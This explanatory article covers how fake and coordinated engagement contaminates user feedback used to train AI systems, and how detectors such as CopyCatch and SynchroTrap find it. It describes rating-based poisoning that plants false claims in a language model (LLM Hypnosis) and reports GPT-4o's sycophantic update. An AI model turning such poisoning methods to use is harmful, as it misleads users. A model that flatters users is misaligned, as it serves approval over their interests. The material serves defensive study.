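# Detecting and removing automated engagement in the feedback used to train AI systems

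## How feedback becomes training data and how automated engagement enters it

Automated engagement is activity on an online service, such as a rating, vote, like, star or share, that software produces in place of a person's own judgement. Platforms have long fought it because it makes things look more popular than they are. It also matters to developers of AI systems, who treat records of engagement as evidence of what people want and train models on them. A fake vote in the training data very slightly changes how the model behaves for everyone who uses it.

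A feedback signal is any recorded user action that a training process treats as evidence of quality or preference. Some of these actions come from automated engagement, and some from coordinated amplification, in which many accounts act together to make an item look more popular. A feedback dataset's contamination is the share that comes from either source. Contamination is hard to find because the database stores a bot's thumbs-up and a person's thumbs-up as the same kind of row.

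### From a click to a changed model

The standard way to train a language model on people's judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. First, a developer trains a language model to follow instructions. Second, the developer collects preference data, which consists of people's judgements that one output is better than another or that a single output is good or bad. The developer uses this data to train a separate model, called a reward model, to score outputs. Third, the language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the language model towards answers that score well.

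Paid annotators supplied most of the early feedback data. Popular applications now also collect it from their users, by asking them to choose between two answers shown side by side or by putting thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under a single answer. Lambert notes that applications differ in whether they use these clicks to train the next model or only to help compare finished models.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta used heart reactions to its AI chatbot's replies to train a model. Users give a heart by holding a finger on a reply and selecting it. The team labeled replies with a heart 1 and those without one 0. Only about 0.1% of replies receive a heart, so the team raised their share to 10% in a dataset of one million examples. It then fitted a reward model to estimate the probability that a reply would receive a heart. A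 larger model produced four candidate answers to each prompt, and the team used the best-scoring one to update it. In the scoring, separate reward models for helpfulness and safety had weights of 0.7 and 0.3, while the heart score had a weight of 0.1 in one version and 0.3 in another.

In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the rate of hearts rose by 9.7% at the lower weight and by 28% at the higher. The model's tone became more bubbly, and when pushed too far, it began closing its replies with "Bye! Sending Love!" Presumably most of the hearts came from real people, but the training still reinforced whatever tended to accompany a heart.

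Interfering with this feedback might also take little effort. A dataset of one million examples with 10% hearts holds about 100,000 positive examples, so 1,000 scripted hearts would make up 1% of them. Han and colleagues call user feedback "occasionally adversarial", but they did no major filtering. A light filter against examples that penalised proper refusals had brought only marginal gains, so they kept the adversarial examples and relied on the safety score to compensate. The safety score addresses harmful answers but not scripted hearts given to harmless ones.

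Other teams use clicks less directly in training. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on a chatbot in production, found that models that predict thumbs-up clicks agreed well with its main reward model but were unsafe to optimise directly. Users tended to click at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common, and they often skipped useful clarifying questions. The team now uses these models only for extra scores when it ranks candidate answers.

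Feedback also reaches models less directly. A platform's ranking model learns from likes and shares which items to show, and so influences what people see and react to next. Developers assembling training text can use counts as a filter without a reward model, keeping only posts above some number of upvotes or code from repositories above some number of stars.

### Turning votes into scores

Votes between two answers need converting into scores, and the usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives every item one number and makes the chance of winning depend only on the difference between two numbers. If answer A has score a and answer B has score b, then

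P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

If A and B have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. Suppose 100 people compare them and 60 prefer A. The score gap a − b that best fits those votes is the natural logarithm of 60/40, or about 0.41. A script then adds 30 votes for B. A now has 60 votes out of 130, and the gap becomes the logarithm of 60/70, or about −0.15. B ranks first although no person has changed their mind, and 21 fake votes would have been enough to put it there.

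A reward model uses the same formula, except that a neural network computes the scores from the text of the prompt and the answer. Training minimises −ln P(chosen answer beats rejected answer), a penalty that grows as the model gives the recorded choice a lower probability. If the model gives A a 60% chance of beating B, one more vote for A moves the score gap in A's favour with a gradient of size 0.4, and one more vote for B moves it the other way with a gradient of size 0.6. A vote against the answer the model favours therefore has a larger effect than a vote for it. Because the network can score text it has never seen, votes on one pair of answers also affect the scores of others. For example, a block of fake votes for long answers about cooking can raise the score of long answers about tax.

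### Where bad feedback comes from

The simplest source of automated engagement is a single account run by a script, which might upvote everything from one author or press buttons at random. Such an account is usually easy to detect because it is so active, and a limit on actions per account limits the damage it can do.

An operator with several hundred accounts can get around the cap by keeping each account within normal limits. *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026) compared 1,140 coordinated bots with 1,140 genuine accounts. Individual bots could look ordinary, but they posted and interacted in highly similar ways.

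People paid to follow instructions are harder to detect. They make every click themselves, but their clicks reflect the judgement of whoever wrote the instructions. The same paper found that accounts in some influence campaigns differed little from ordinary accounts in their patterns of action, and it notes that some campaigns employ people.

AI agents acting as users are the newest source of automated engagement. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) contrasts them with traditional bots, which often follow predefined routines. An agent takes in a page's content, decides what to do and then clicks, and the wording of its user's prompt affects the pattern of activity it leaves. In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) recorded 1,025 sessions of the language model Claude driving a Chrome browser and used them to test detectors that sort visitors into humans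 and bots. A simple neural network misclassified 39.1% of the agent sessions as human, and a transformer-based detector misclassified 34.5%. XGBoost, a tree-based method, misclassified none, but the team considers its success brittle because it relied on incidental features such as missing scroll events.

When the team added "agent" as a third label, its detectors caught every agent session, even those that replayed recorded human cursor movements. They could do so because Playwright, the software that operated the browser, does not emit the raw pointer and wheel signals of a physical mouse. An agent that controls the browser by other means might not leave that gap. The human sessions also came from people solving CAPTCHAs, while the agents filled in forms, read Wikipedia and logged in to test sites. Because the detectors were separating different activities as well as different visitors,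 the perfect detection rate may not hold for a rating button on a live service.

Agents also make automated engagement harder to define. An agent's five-star hotel rating conveys a person's judgement if its user said she loved the place, but not if the agent chose the number of stars itself.

### Automated, coordinated, inauthentic

An account is automated if software operates it, coordinated if it acts together with others, and inauthentic if it misrepresents who is behind it. People often use these terms interchangeably, but *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (Cinelli, Cresci and colleagues, 2022) treats coordination as independent of the other two, and examples of most combinations are easy to find.

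| Example | Automated | Coordinated | Inauthentic |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bot that declares itself a bot and works alone | yes | no | no |
| A person running one fake account | no | no | yes |
| Fans who vote together for a favourite | no | yes | no |
| Trolls who harass a target from false personas | no | yes | yes |
| A network of scripted accounts posing as people | yes | yes | yes |

The distinction matters for detection. *Coordinated Behavior on Social Media in 2019 UK General Election* (2020) examined tweets about the election and found broadly similar automation scores across political communities whatever their level of coordination, with one exception. It suggests that bot detection may be the wrong tool for finding coordinated manipulation. *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 125 studies, notes that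 researchers commonly use bot scores as a stand-in for authenticity, which wrongly flags self-declared bots and misses human trolls.

Platforms define inauthentic activity to suit their own rules. In June 2020, teenagers organised on TikTok to reserve tickets they did not intend to use for a Donald Trump rally in Tulsa. Mannocci and colleagues report that Facebook's head of security said the company would not have acted against such a campaign, because it used no fake accounts and did not aim to mislead Facebook's users. Someone training a model to predict demand for rallies would still want to remove those reservations. For training, each recorded action should reflect one person's own judgement of the item. This test would keep a dissident's honest ratings under a false name but exclude clicks that a real customer was paid to make.

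Contaminated feedback also differs from false text planted in training data, because it changes which text or answers the training process rewards rather than adding text to the data. Fact-checking will not find it, since every sentence involved may be true and the problem is who clicked and why. When upvotes are used to select training text, fake votes can also lift planted text over the selection threshold.

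### Three kinds of evidence

Timing is the most direct clue. People who like the same post usually do so at scattered moments, while scripts and workers on a schedule tend to act at about the same time. Analysts choose a time window, the longest gap at which two accounts' actions still count as simultaneous, and look for lockstep behaviour, in which a group acts on the same items within the same short windows. The studies in Mannocci and colleagues' survey use windows from one second to eleven days. The placement of the windows also matters. If ten-second windows run back to back, likes at 9 and 11 seconds past the minute fall in different windows and are not counted as simultaneous. Starting a window at each action avoids this problem. Short windows suit tightly run operations, while looser human activity needs longer ones. Timing alone can mislead, since breaking news also brings many genuine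 users at once.

A second approach is to look for accounts that act alike, whether or not they act at the same moment. Cinelli and colleagues listed the tweets each account had shared and measured the similarity of every pair of accounts. They gave popular tweets less weight because sharing the same obscure tweet is stronger evidence that two accounts act alike. These measurements form a similarity network, a graph whose nodes are accounts and whose weighted links show how similar their behaviour is. Densely linked groups in the graph are account clusters. The team kept the strongest 1% of links and counted the accounts they connected as coordinated. Because some links always fall in the top 1%, this rule will label accounts as coordinated even in a dataset with no coordination. It would help to test the suspicious links against a null model, a statistical description of how independent,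 genuine users would behave. However, Mannocci and colleagues report that the field has no well-defined null models and that researchers typically set their thresholds arbitrarily.

Finally, the judgements themselves can help identify automated or paid accounts. An account that presses buttons at random will agree with other people about as often as expected by chance, and one paid to promote a product will favour it far more than others do. But honest people also disagree with each other and give inconsistent answers. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports that one annotator scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. In a second dataset, where annotators scored how harmful prompts were, 16.7% of paired scores for differently worded but equivalent prompts were more than 30 points apart. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) tested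 three filters on subjective labelling tasks and found that most spammers' labels resembled those of good annotators. The filters could reliably identify only a minority of spammers, who tended to follow a fixed pattern.

### Counting a detector's mistakes

Suppose a service holds 1,000,000 ratings, of which 10,000 (1%) are automated and 990,000 are genuine. A detector flags 90% of the automated ratings (its recall) and wrongly flags 2% of the genuine ones (its false positive rate). If the service deletes everything flagged, it removes 9,000 automated ratings and 19,800 genuine ones. The detector's precision, the share of flagged ratings that are automated, is therefore 31%. Of the 971,200 ratings left, 1,000 are automated, so contamination has fallen from 1% to about 0.1%.

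The detector has cut contamination roughly tenfold, but more than two thirds of the ratings it removed were genuine. Its precision is low because genuine ratings outnumber fake ones by 99 to 1, so even a small false positive rate can produce more false flags than correct ones. To reach 90% precision here, the same detector would need a false positive rate of about 0.1%.

A precision figure therefore means little unless the reader knows the share of bots in the test data. Researchers often test on balanced sets, with as many bots as people, and on such a set the detector above would show a precision of 98%. Recall is hard to measure because it requires knowing about the fakes that the detector missed. Mannocci and colleagues say that reliable labels are scarce and that many studies judge a method by inspecting what it flagged.

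Detectors do not err at random, so the genuine ratings they remove can come disproportionately from one group. Suppose a detector wrongly removes 19,800 of 990,000 genuine ratings, all from people who behave a little like bots because they rate quickly from a shared office network. If that group had supplied 50,000 ratings, it would lose 40% of them, and its share of the data would fall from 5% to 3.1%. A reward model would then learn less about what those people prefer, whereas losing a random 2% of all genuine ratings would hardly matter.

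Filtering out unreliable annotators can also remove genuine differences of opinion. In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, removing more annotators generally narrowed the range of views without improving spammer detection, so the filters worked best when they removed very few people. Ghafouri and colleagues found that dropping the least consistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. The less consistent half had rated prompts about 13 points less harmful on average, so the filter shifted the data towards stricter judgements. Demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little of the variation in consistency, and a check on the demographic balance of the remaining annotators could easily miss the shift. They leave open whether the filtering would improve a reward model.

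## Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from chatbot users

When a company trains its chatbot on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, anyone with an account can add to its preference data.

### What companies disclose

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. It began withdrawing the update on 28 April because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it trains its models partly with thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

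OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that its training combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It did not measure how much the ratings contributed, but noted that users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

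OpenAI attributed these ratings to ordinary users, and neither post mentions bots. Honest ratings were apparently enough to help make a model worse. Before release, OpenAI had also tried the update on a small number of users, in a type of test that counts thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and the results looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. Fake ratings that reached both the training data and such a test could make a damaged model look like an improvement. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had since "changed how we use feedback", but did not explain how.

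Other companies train on what users do after receiving an answer. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, does this. Cursor collects billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from live use of its Composer model, turns users' responses into rewards, updates the model and tests it. The cycle takes about five hours. In a live comparison, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

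Such a short cycle leaves little time to find automated engagement. If a detector needed a week of activity to recognise a group of accounts, Cursor could have released more than 30 new versions by then. Cursor also found that discarding data can have side effects. It used to drop examples in which Composer issued an invalid command to a software tool. Composer then learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because it was not penalised for those failures. Cursor now keeps the invalid commands as negative examples.

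Developers do not always consider how easily someone could fake a feedback signal. Han and colleagues, who trained Meta's chatbot on heart reactions, recommend signals that are plentiful, easy to interpret and correlated with long-term satisfaction. Their criteria do not include resistance to manipulation.

No company appears to have publicly reported that bots corrupted its chatbot ratings. The closest accounts come from Meta, whose researchers studied human trolls who deliberately gave its public chatbots bad feedback. The lack of reports is only weak evidence that the problem is rare, since companies publish little about how they check ratings and may miss well-disguised fakes.

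### How few ratings can change a model

Hilel, Andreas and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, tested whether a single user could plant false claims in a model through ratings. Their simulated attacker could write prompts and rate answers but not edit the answers, roughly the access any chatbot user has. The team trained Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with seven billion parameters, using Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO). KTO learns directly from single answers marked good or bad, without pairs of answers or a separate reward model. It makes answers with a thumbs-up more likely, and answers with a thumbs-down less likely, than they are in a frozen copy of the model.

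For each rating, KTO computes a penalty that training tries to reduce:

penalty = 1 − σ(f × β × (r − z))

Here f is 1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down. r is the logarithm of the ratio between the answer's probability under the model in training and its probability under the frozen copy, and z measures how far the model has drifted from that copy on the prompt as a whole. β, which was 0.1 in these experiments, sets the balance between following the ratings and staying close to the copy. σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. At the start of training r and z are both zero, so every rating affects the probability of its own answer equally strongly, whoever gave it.

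In one experiment, the attacker tried to plant claims about an invented animal called a wag. The attacker supplied 200 of the 2,000 ratings in the dataset, and the rest were ordinary. Researchers measured how often the model gave the planted answer a higher probability on questions with two possible answers. That share rose from 5% before training to 51% with one version of the attack and 65% with another. An attacker who could also write the answers reached 97%. Scores on TinyMMLU, a short test of general knowledge, stayed around 60%, so a routine check of the model's abilities would probably have missed the change.

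The team next planted four false financial headlines, including one about a 9% fall in the S&P 500 share index. It varied the numbers of bad and ordinary ratings and ran the training 240 times for each combination. With 2,000 ordinary ratings in the data, adding 1,000 bad ones raised the share of planted answers from about 27% to 85%. With 10,000 ordinary ratings, adding 1,000 bad ones had a smaller effect, raising the share from 32% to 73%.

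The ordinary ratings could not cancel the attack because they concerned other subjects. When fake votes reverse the ranking of two answers, more honest votes on the same two answers can restore it, but a thumbs-up for a recipe does not contradict a false report about the stock market. Zephyr had also already been trained on the dataset that supplied the ordinary ratings, so it had little left to learn from them. New ratings from real users might have diluted the attack more.

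Two-option questions also overstate the effect a user would notice. In a 2026 workshop version of the work, Hilel, Bhagwat and colleagues let the model answer in its own words. The success rate was 11% for the planted claims about the invented animal, compared with 65% on two-option questions, and 8% for the false financial news, compared with 86.7%. Even 8% would matter for a common question, but the attack is much weaker than the two-option results suggest.

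According to the abstract of the workshop version of *LLM Hypnosis*, the effect persists with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model directly on pairs of answers, so the problem is not limited to KTO. The detailed 2025 results come from one small model and a handful of planted claims, and Hilel and colleagues acknowledge that companies may already filter out such ratings. Their model also learned from ratings alone, whereas OpenAI and Meta combine user feedback with other reward signals, which might limit the damage.

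### Why theory suggests a larger number

Some theoretical work seems to contradict these results. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) summarises earlier research as showing that an attacker must add many bad pairs to a stored dataset, and that the number needed grows in proportion to the dataset's original size. If so, an attack that works against 10,000 honest ratings would need a thousand times as many bad ratings to work against ten million.

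The earlier research, *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025), supports a weaker conclusion. In it, an attacker adds pairs of answers until the trained model behaves almost exactly like a target model. Honest pairs that disagree with the target pull training away from it. Each added pair can counter only a limited amount of that pull, so the number the attacker needs depends on how strong the pull is.

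For conversations with a single question and answer, one of their results gives an upper bound of about

(λw² + 2nw) / 0.28

where n is the number of honest pairs, w is the size of the reward model's parameters that would produce the target behaviour, and λ is the strength of a penalty on large parameters. With w = 1, a negligible λ and 10,000 honest pairs, the bound is about 72,000 bad pairs.

That number would be enough for the attack, but a much smaller one might be too. Showing that an attacker needs many pairs would require a lower bound that grows with the dataset. Nika and colleagues derive a lower bound only for DPO, and it shrinks as honest data are added. For a large enough dataset, it falls below zero and so doesn't rule out an attack with very few pairs.

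The experiments and the theory also start from different assumptions:

| | Planting a claim through ratings | Matching a target model |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's aim | A few false claims | Chosen behaviour across all prompts |
| Test of success | The planted answer is more probable than the normal one | The whole model is close to the target |
| Type of model | A neural network with seven billion parameters | A simplified model based on a fixed list of features |
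| Attacker's control | Prompts and ratings | Full knowledge of the system and control over both answers in a pair |
| Honest data | Ratings on unrelated subjects | Any pairs, including ones that oppose the target |

The difference in aims probably matters most. An attacker who wants to control a model's behaviour everywhere has to outweigh honest data on every subject, but planting one claim only requires outweighing the data about that claim, and for an invented animal there are none. The theory allows for such cases, since its attacker needs no bad pairs if the honest data already lead to the target. A few hundred ratings may therefore be enough for an obscure subject, while a claim that thousands of users have rated honestly should be harder to change.

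Yang and colleagues prove a minimum number of labels that an attacker must reverse when the labels are already in the dataset. In their simplified version of DPO, each reversal changes the direction of training by a fixed amount, at most 2β. If the honest data pull away from the attacker's target with strength G, the attacker must reverse at least G/(2β) labels. This minimum does not apply to the attack in *LLM Hypnosis*, because an ordinary chatbot user cannot reverse other people's ratings. Both theories also assume one round of training on stored data, while a company that keeps retraining on new feedback gives an attacker repeated opportunities.

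### What a detector could look for

One account can supply a few hundred ratings without looking especially active. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023), a Meta study of a public chatbot, found that 31% of users gave ratings. Users gave a thumbs-up to 2.6% of the chatbot's messages and a thumbs-down to 2.2%. If raters chatted as much as other users, they rated about 15% of the messages they received. At that rate, an account would need to receive about 1,300 messages to give 200 ratings, or 43 messages a day for a month. A keen user might well exceed that. An attacker could also spread the ratings over 20 accounts, each giving ten.

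The content of the ratings may be more revealing. Someone who wants to plant a claim has to return to the same subject many times, so their prompts are likely to resemble each other more than an ordinary user's do. A service could measure the similarity between rated prompts and look for accounts, or groups of accounts, that keep rating near-identical ones. The attacker would also consistently rate answers up when they support the claim and down when they contradict it.

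A service that relied on repetitive prompts or one-sided ratings alone could remove honest ratings. A nurse might ask similar questions about drug doses all day, and anyone who knows a fact may vote down every answer that gets it wrong. Both signs together are stronger evidence of an attack, particularly if other users rate the same claim differently. For obscure subjects, however, there may be no other users to compare with. An attacker could also reword the prompts and mix in honest ratings on other subjects. Hilel and colleagues did not test a detector, so it is unclear how well these signs would work in practice.

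Meta's research on trolls suggests judging a user's whole record instead of each message separately. *BlenderBot 3* (2022) compared ways of learning from a mix of helpful users and trolls. Methods that considered each user's record worked best because trolls tended to misbehave repeatedly. When half the users were trolls, removing data based on each user's record left an error rate of 23%. Adding checks on individual examples reduced it to 12%, compared with 5% when all users were helpful.

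A user's past ratings are less useful against someone who lies about only one thing. *Learning to love diligent trolls* (2023) tested a method that collects several labels from each person and estimates how that person tends to rate. The method recovered the correct labels even when most users were trolls, as long as the trolls were consistent with one another, but it did worse when they answered at random. Presumably, labels from a person who is always wrong are as informative as labels from one who is always right. An attacker who rates honestly on every subject except the planted claim would build a good record and might escape this method.

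### What user feedback adds

A company could avoid fake ratings by replacing its users' ratings with another language model's judgments, but it would lose useful information, according to Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*. They took answers to 500 difficult prompts and made four flawed versions of each, for example by swapping a name or reversing a condition. Language models then revised the flawed answers with and without simulated user feedback that explained how to fix them.

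A larger model fixed 95.6% of the errors with feedback and 86.3% without it. A smaller model gained about 32 percentage points in one comparison. Telling the models only that the answer was wrong, much like a thumbs-down, still added 3.4 points for the larger model and 10.3 for the smaller one.

The team then selected cases in which the larger model had fixed the error only with feedback. They asked a strong language model to compare its revisions with and without feedback, allowing ties. The language model chose the corrected answer in only 54.6% of these cases. In a similar test with feedback from real conversations, it chose the answer that addressed the user's complaint in just 34% of cases.

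The result for real conversations is less reliable because the automated check the team used to decide whether a revision had solved the problem agreed only weakly with human annotators. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.24 for real conversations and 0.81 for the deliberately inserted errors. The team used written feedback to revise answers on the spot. It expects similar benefits from using feedback in training, but it did not test this.

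Even honest feedback needs filtering. The team's filter classed only 47.9% of the feedback in the real conversations as relevant to everyone who might ask the same question. A user's complaint that a pasta recipe is not vegan, for example, is useful feedback about that user's needs, but a model should not learn from it to make every pasta recipe vegan.

These results are also a reason not to use a language model to decide which ratings to delete. Some ratings that differ from the model's will be fake, but others will come from users who noticed a mistake that the model failed to detect. Deleting them all would remove some of the most useful feedback along with the fakes.

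## Page likes on Facebook

A like on a Facebook page reveals less than a chatbot rating because it records only an account, a page and a time, with no prompt or answer to examine. Facebook still found large numbers of fake likes in such records with two systems, CopyCatch (2013) and SynchroTrap (2014). The results are dated, since Facebook and its attackers have had more than ten years to change their methods, but the papers on the two systems explain in unusual detail how detection by timing and account clusters works.

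When a user likes a page, its posts can appear in that user's feed, and friends may see the like. A high count also makes a page look popular, so some owners pay for likes. Each account can like a page only once, so a seller who promises 1,000 likes needs 1,000 accounts. Beutel, Xu and colleagues (2013) point out in *CopyCatch* that because accounts are hard to obtain, sellers use the same ones for many customers. CopyCatch looks for the pattern this reuse leaves.

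### The pattern CopyCatch looks for

CopyCatch represents likes as a bipartite graph, a network with two kinds of node in which every link joins one kind to the other. Here the nodes are users and pages, and each link is a like with a time attached. A group is suspicious if it contains at least n users and at least m pages and meets two conditions:

- Every user in the group has liked every page in the group.
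- For each page there is a moment t such that every user in the group liked that page within Δt of t.

The time window for each page is therefore 2Δt long. In this invented example, n and m are both 3 and the windows last two hours:

| Account | Page A | Page B | Page C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Monday 09:10 | Thursday 20:05 | Saturday 14:30 |
| 2 | Monday 09:40 | Thursday 20:50 | Saturday 14:45 |
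| 3 | Monday 10:20 | Thursday 21:15 | Saturday 15:50 |
| 4 | Monday 09:30 | Wednesday 08:00 | no like |

Accounts 1, 2 and 3 form a suspicious group. Account 4 liked page A at about the same time, as many genuine users might, but its likes don't match theirs on any other page.

Each page has its own time window, and the windows can be months apart. Earlier methods used a single window for all of a group's activity, so a seller could wait for it to end and then start again. With separate windows, a group that liked four pages together in January is still recognisable when it likes a fifth in July, if the data go back that far.

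In real groups, unlike the one in the table, some accounts miss a page or act late. CopyCatch therefore has a setting ρ, the share of the group's pages on which an account must match. At ρ = 0.9, an account can miss one page in ten and still belong to the group.

### How the search works

Checking every possible group is infeasible because there are about 8 × 10²⁷ ways to choose five pages from a million, even before considering users and times. Finding such groups is also NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in a manageable time as the graph grows.

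CopyCatch instead starts with a guess and improves it:

1. It picks one like at random, which supplies a first page and the centre of a first time window.
2. It finds the users whose likes fall inside the current windows on enough of the current pages.
3. It looks at what else those users liked, keeps the pages that most of them have in common and moves the centre of each window to the average time of their likes.
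4. It repeats the second and third steps for a fixed number of rounds.

Many genuine users qualify at first because they need to match on only one page, but most drop out as the algorithm adds pages. The algorithm tends to find a seller's other accounts and customers when it starts from a like by one of the seller's accounts, but it may find nothing when it starts from a random like of a popular band.

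Beutel and colleagues proved that a slower version of the search always settles on an answer, because it changes a page or a window only if the new choice covers at least as many suspicious likes as the old one, and the number of likes is finite. The answer may only be the best group near the starting point, but this suits Facebook, which wants to find many separate attacks and can start thousands of searches at once. They did not prove the same for the faster version described above, but it levelled off within a few rounds on Facebook's data. They ran it on as many as 10.4 billion likes, using a cluster of more than 1,000 computers.

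### What CopyCatch found

The team first tried to estimate how many attacks the search would miss. It ran CopyCatch 20 times on 3.3 billion likes, with 1,000 random starting points each time. After the eleventh run, an average of only 13% of the users caught in each run were new. The team concluded that it had found most of the attacks, but repeated runs could also keep finding the same large groups and missing the same small ones.

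A test on artificial data suggests that small groups are a weakness. The team planted 20 attacks in a graph with 410 million links and ran the search once from 5,000 starting points. It caught nearly all the attackers in large groups and flagged no innocent users, but it did poorly on groups of 50 users and 25 pages, the smallest that met its definition. More runs would help, because 20 attacks of that size add only about 25,000 likes, so on average fewer than one of the 5,000 starting points would land on any of them.

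In February 2013, Facebook staff investigated 22 randomly chosen groups that CopyCatch had caught on the live service. All 22 had used deceit. Five groups used fake accounts, 13 used malicious browser extensions, one used other malware, two used stolen login details, and one used social engineering, which tricks people into helping an attacker. The result is strong, but the sample is small. Even if 13% of all the groups caught were innocent, a random sample of 22 would include no innocent groups about one time in 20.

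Seventeen of the groups had used real people's accounts. Deleting everything from those accounts would also have deleted their owners' genuine likes, so Facebook removed only a portion of the past month's likes. It also stopped the accounts from liking pages for a month, which presumably blocked some genuine likes. In a training dataset, removing only the suspicious feedback would preserve more honest feedback than removing the accounts.

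### Comparing accounts in pairs

CopyCatch relies on each account being able to like a page only once. Cao, Yang and colleagues (2014), in *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks*, wanted to cover actions that an account can repeat, such as logging in or uploading photos. They report that the computation CopyCatch needs grows exponentially with the number of repetitions. Their system, SynchroTrap, starts by comparing pairs of accounts.

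SynchroTrap reduces every action to an account, a time and an object, such as the page for a like or the IP address for a login. Two accounts' actions match if they involve the same object and happen within a set time of each other, for example an hour. SynchroTrap searches for matches in windows twice that long, each starting halfway through the previous one, so that it doesn't miss pairs of actions that fall on either side of a boundary between windows. It then discards duplicate matches found in the overlaps.

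It then measures how much of the two accounts' activity matches, using Jaccard similarity:

similarity = matches / (actions by A + actions by B − matches)

Subtracting the matches prevents the formula from counting them twice. If two accounts have five likes each and four of them match, their similarity is 4 / (5 + 5 − 4) = 4/6, or 0.67. Similarity ranges from 0 for no matches to 1 for identical activity.

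### Could the matches be a coincidence?

Suppose two people like the same page at independent, uniformly random times in a 30-day (720-hour) period. The probability that the second like falls within two hours of the first, a four-hour window, is about 4/720, or 0.56%. If they like the same four pages, the probability that their likes are within two hours of each other on all four is 0.0056 to the fourth power, or about one in a billion.

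Such a match between two accounts is weak evidence in a large dataset, because there are so many pairs. If a million people have liked the same four pages, they form about 500 billion pairs, and roughly 480 of those would match on all four by chance. Larger matching groups are much less likely. Among the same million people, the expected number of accounts that match two others on every page is about 0.5, and the expected number that match three others is about 0.0001. A matching group of 20 would be almost impossible to explain by chance.

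People like pages more at some times of day than at others, because they sleep, work and look at their phones in the evening. If everyone used Facebook only during the same eight hours each day, the chance of a match on one page would rise to about 1.5%. Four matches would become nearly 50 times as likely, and the million people would produce about 23,000 matching pairs, instead of the 480 expected if they liked pages at uniformly random times.

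Popular events cause a bigger problem. Suppose the four pages belong to bands at a music festival, and half of their fans like all four during a two-hour television broadcast. Any two fans then have at least a one in four chance of matching on every page. The matches are not independent, because the broadcast causes them all, so multiplying the four probabilities would greatly underestimate this chance.

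A minimum group size does not solve this problem, because the broadcast could create a cluster of thousands of genuine fans. Later behaviour is more useful, because fans will like different things at different times, while a seller's accounts will tend to move together to the next customer. If two fans each give 16 other likes that do not match, their similarity falls to 4/36, or 0.11. SynchroTrap therefore adds up matches over a longer period, such as a week, before it groups accounts.

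### From pairs to clusters

SynchroTrap groups accounts by single-linkage hierarchical clustering. Each account starts in its own cluster, and the method repeatedly merges the two clusters that contain the most similar pair of accounts. Merging stops when no remaining pair is similar enough. Cao and colleagues noticed that they could get the same result faster by linking every pair above the similarity threshold and treating each connected set of accounts as a cluster.

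A cluster can contain accounts that have no page likes in common. Suppose account A likes pages 1 to 4, B likes pages 3 to 6 and C likes pages 5 to 8, with every shared page liked at the same time. A and B have a similarity of 2/6, or 0.33, and so do B and C. With a threshold of 0.3, all three are placed in one cluster because B links A to C. This helps find a seller who sends different mixtures of accounts to different customers, but a single chance link can also add a genuine user to a seller's cluster.

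Facebook took two precautions against such mistakes. It discarded clusters of fewer than 200 accounts, because its security team had found that almost every account in larger ones was malicious. It also cancelled an account's action only if every other account in the cluster had taken at least one matching action, so the owner of a hijacked account could keep most of their own likes.

Facebook's threshold of 200 accounts may be too high for a training dataset. A group of 150 accounts giving seven hearts each could have supplied 1% of the positive examples in Han and colleagues' chatbot data without reaching that threshold.

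The two systems would also catch different sellers:

| | CopyCatch | SynchroTrap |
|---|---|---|
| Actions covered | Actions an account can take once per object | Actions an account can also repeat |
| Starting point | A random like | Every pair of accounts that acted on the same object |
| What makes a group | A set of pages that nearly all members liked together | A chain of similar pairs |
| Effect of unrelated likes | None | They lower the similarity |

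Hijacked accounts also contain their owners' genuine likes, which lower the similarity between the accounts. If two such accounts each have five matching paid likes and 45 genuine ones that do not match, their Jaccard similarity is 5/95, or about 0.05. SynchroTrap would probably miss them at any threshold strict enough to avoid flagging ordinary users. CopyCatch does not count the genuine likes, so it could still find the group.

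### What SynchroTrap found

Cao and colleagues studied SynchroTrap's results for August 2013, when Facebook and Instagram were using it on five kinds of action. It detected 1,156 campaigns involving more than two million accounts. In 201 of these campaigns, a total of 730,000 accounts produced 357 million page likes, or about 490 per account.

Security staff checked random samples of the accounts SynchroTrap caught for page likes and confirmed that 99.0% were malicious. At that precision, about 7,300 of the 730,000 accounts caught would be false positives. SynchroTrap caught 555,000 accounts that Facebook's other defences had missed, but nobody knows how many malicious accounts it missed itself.

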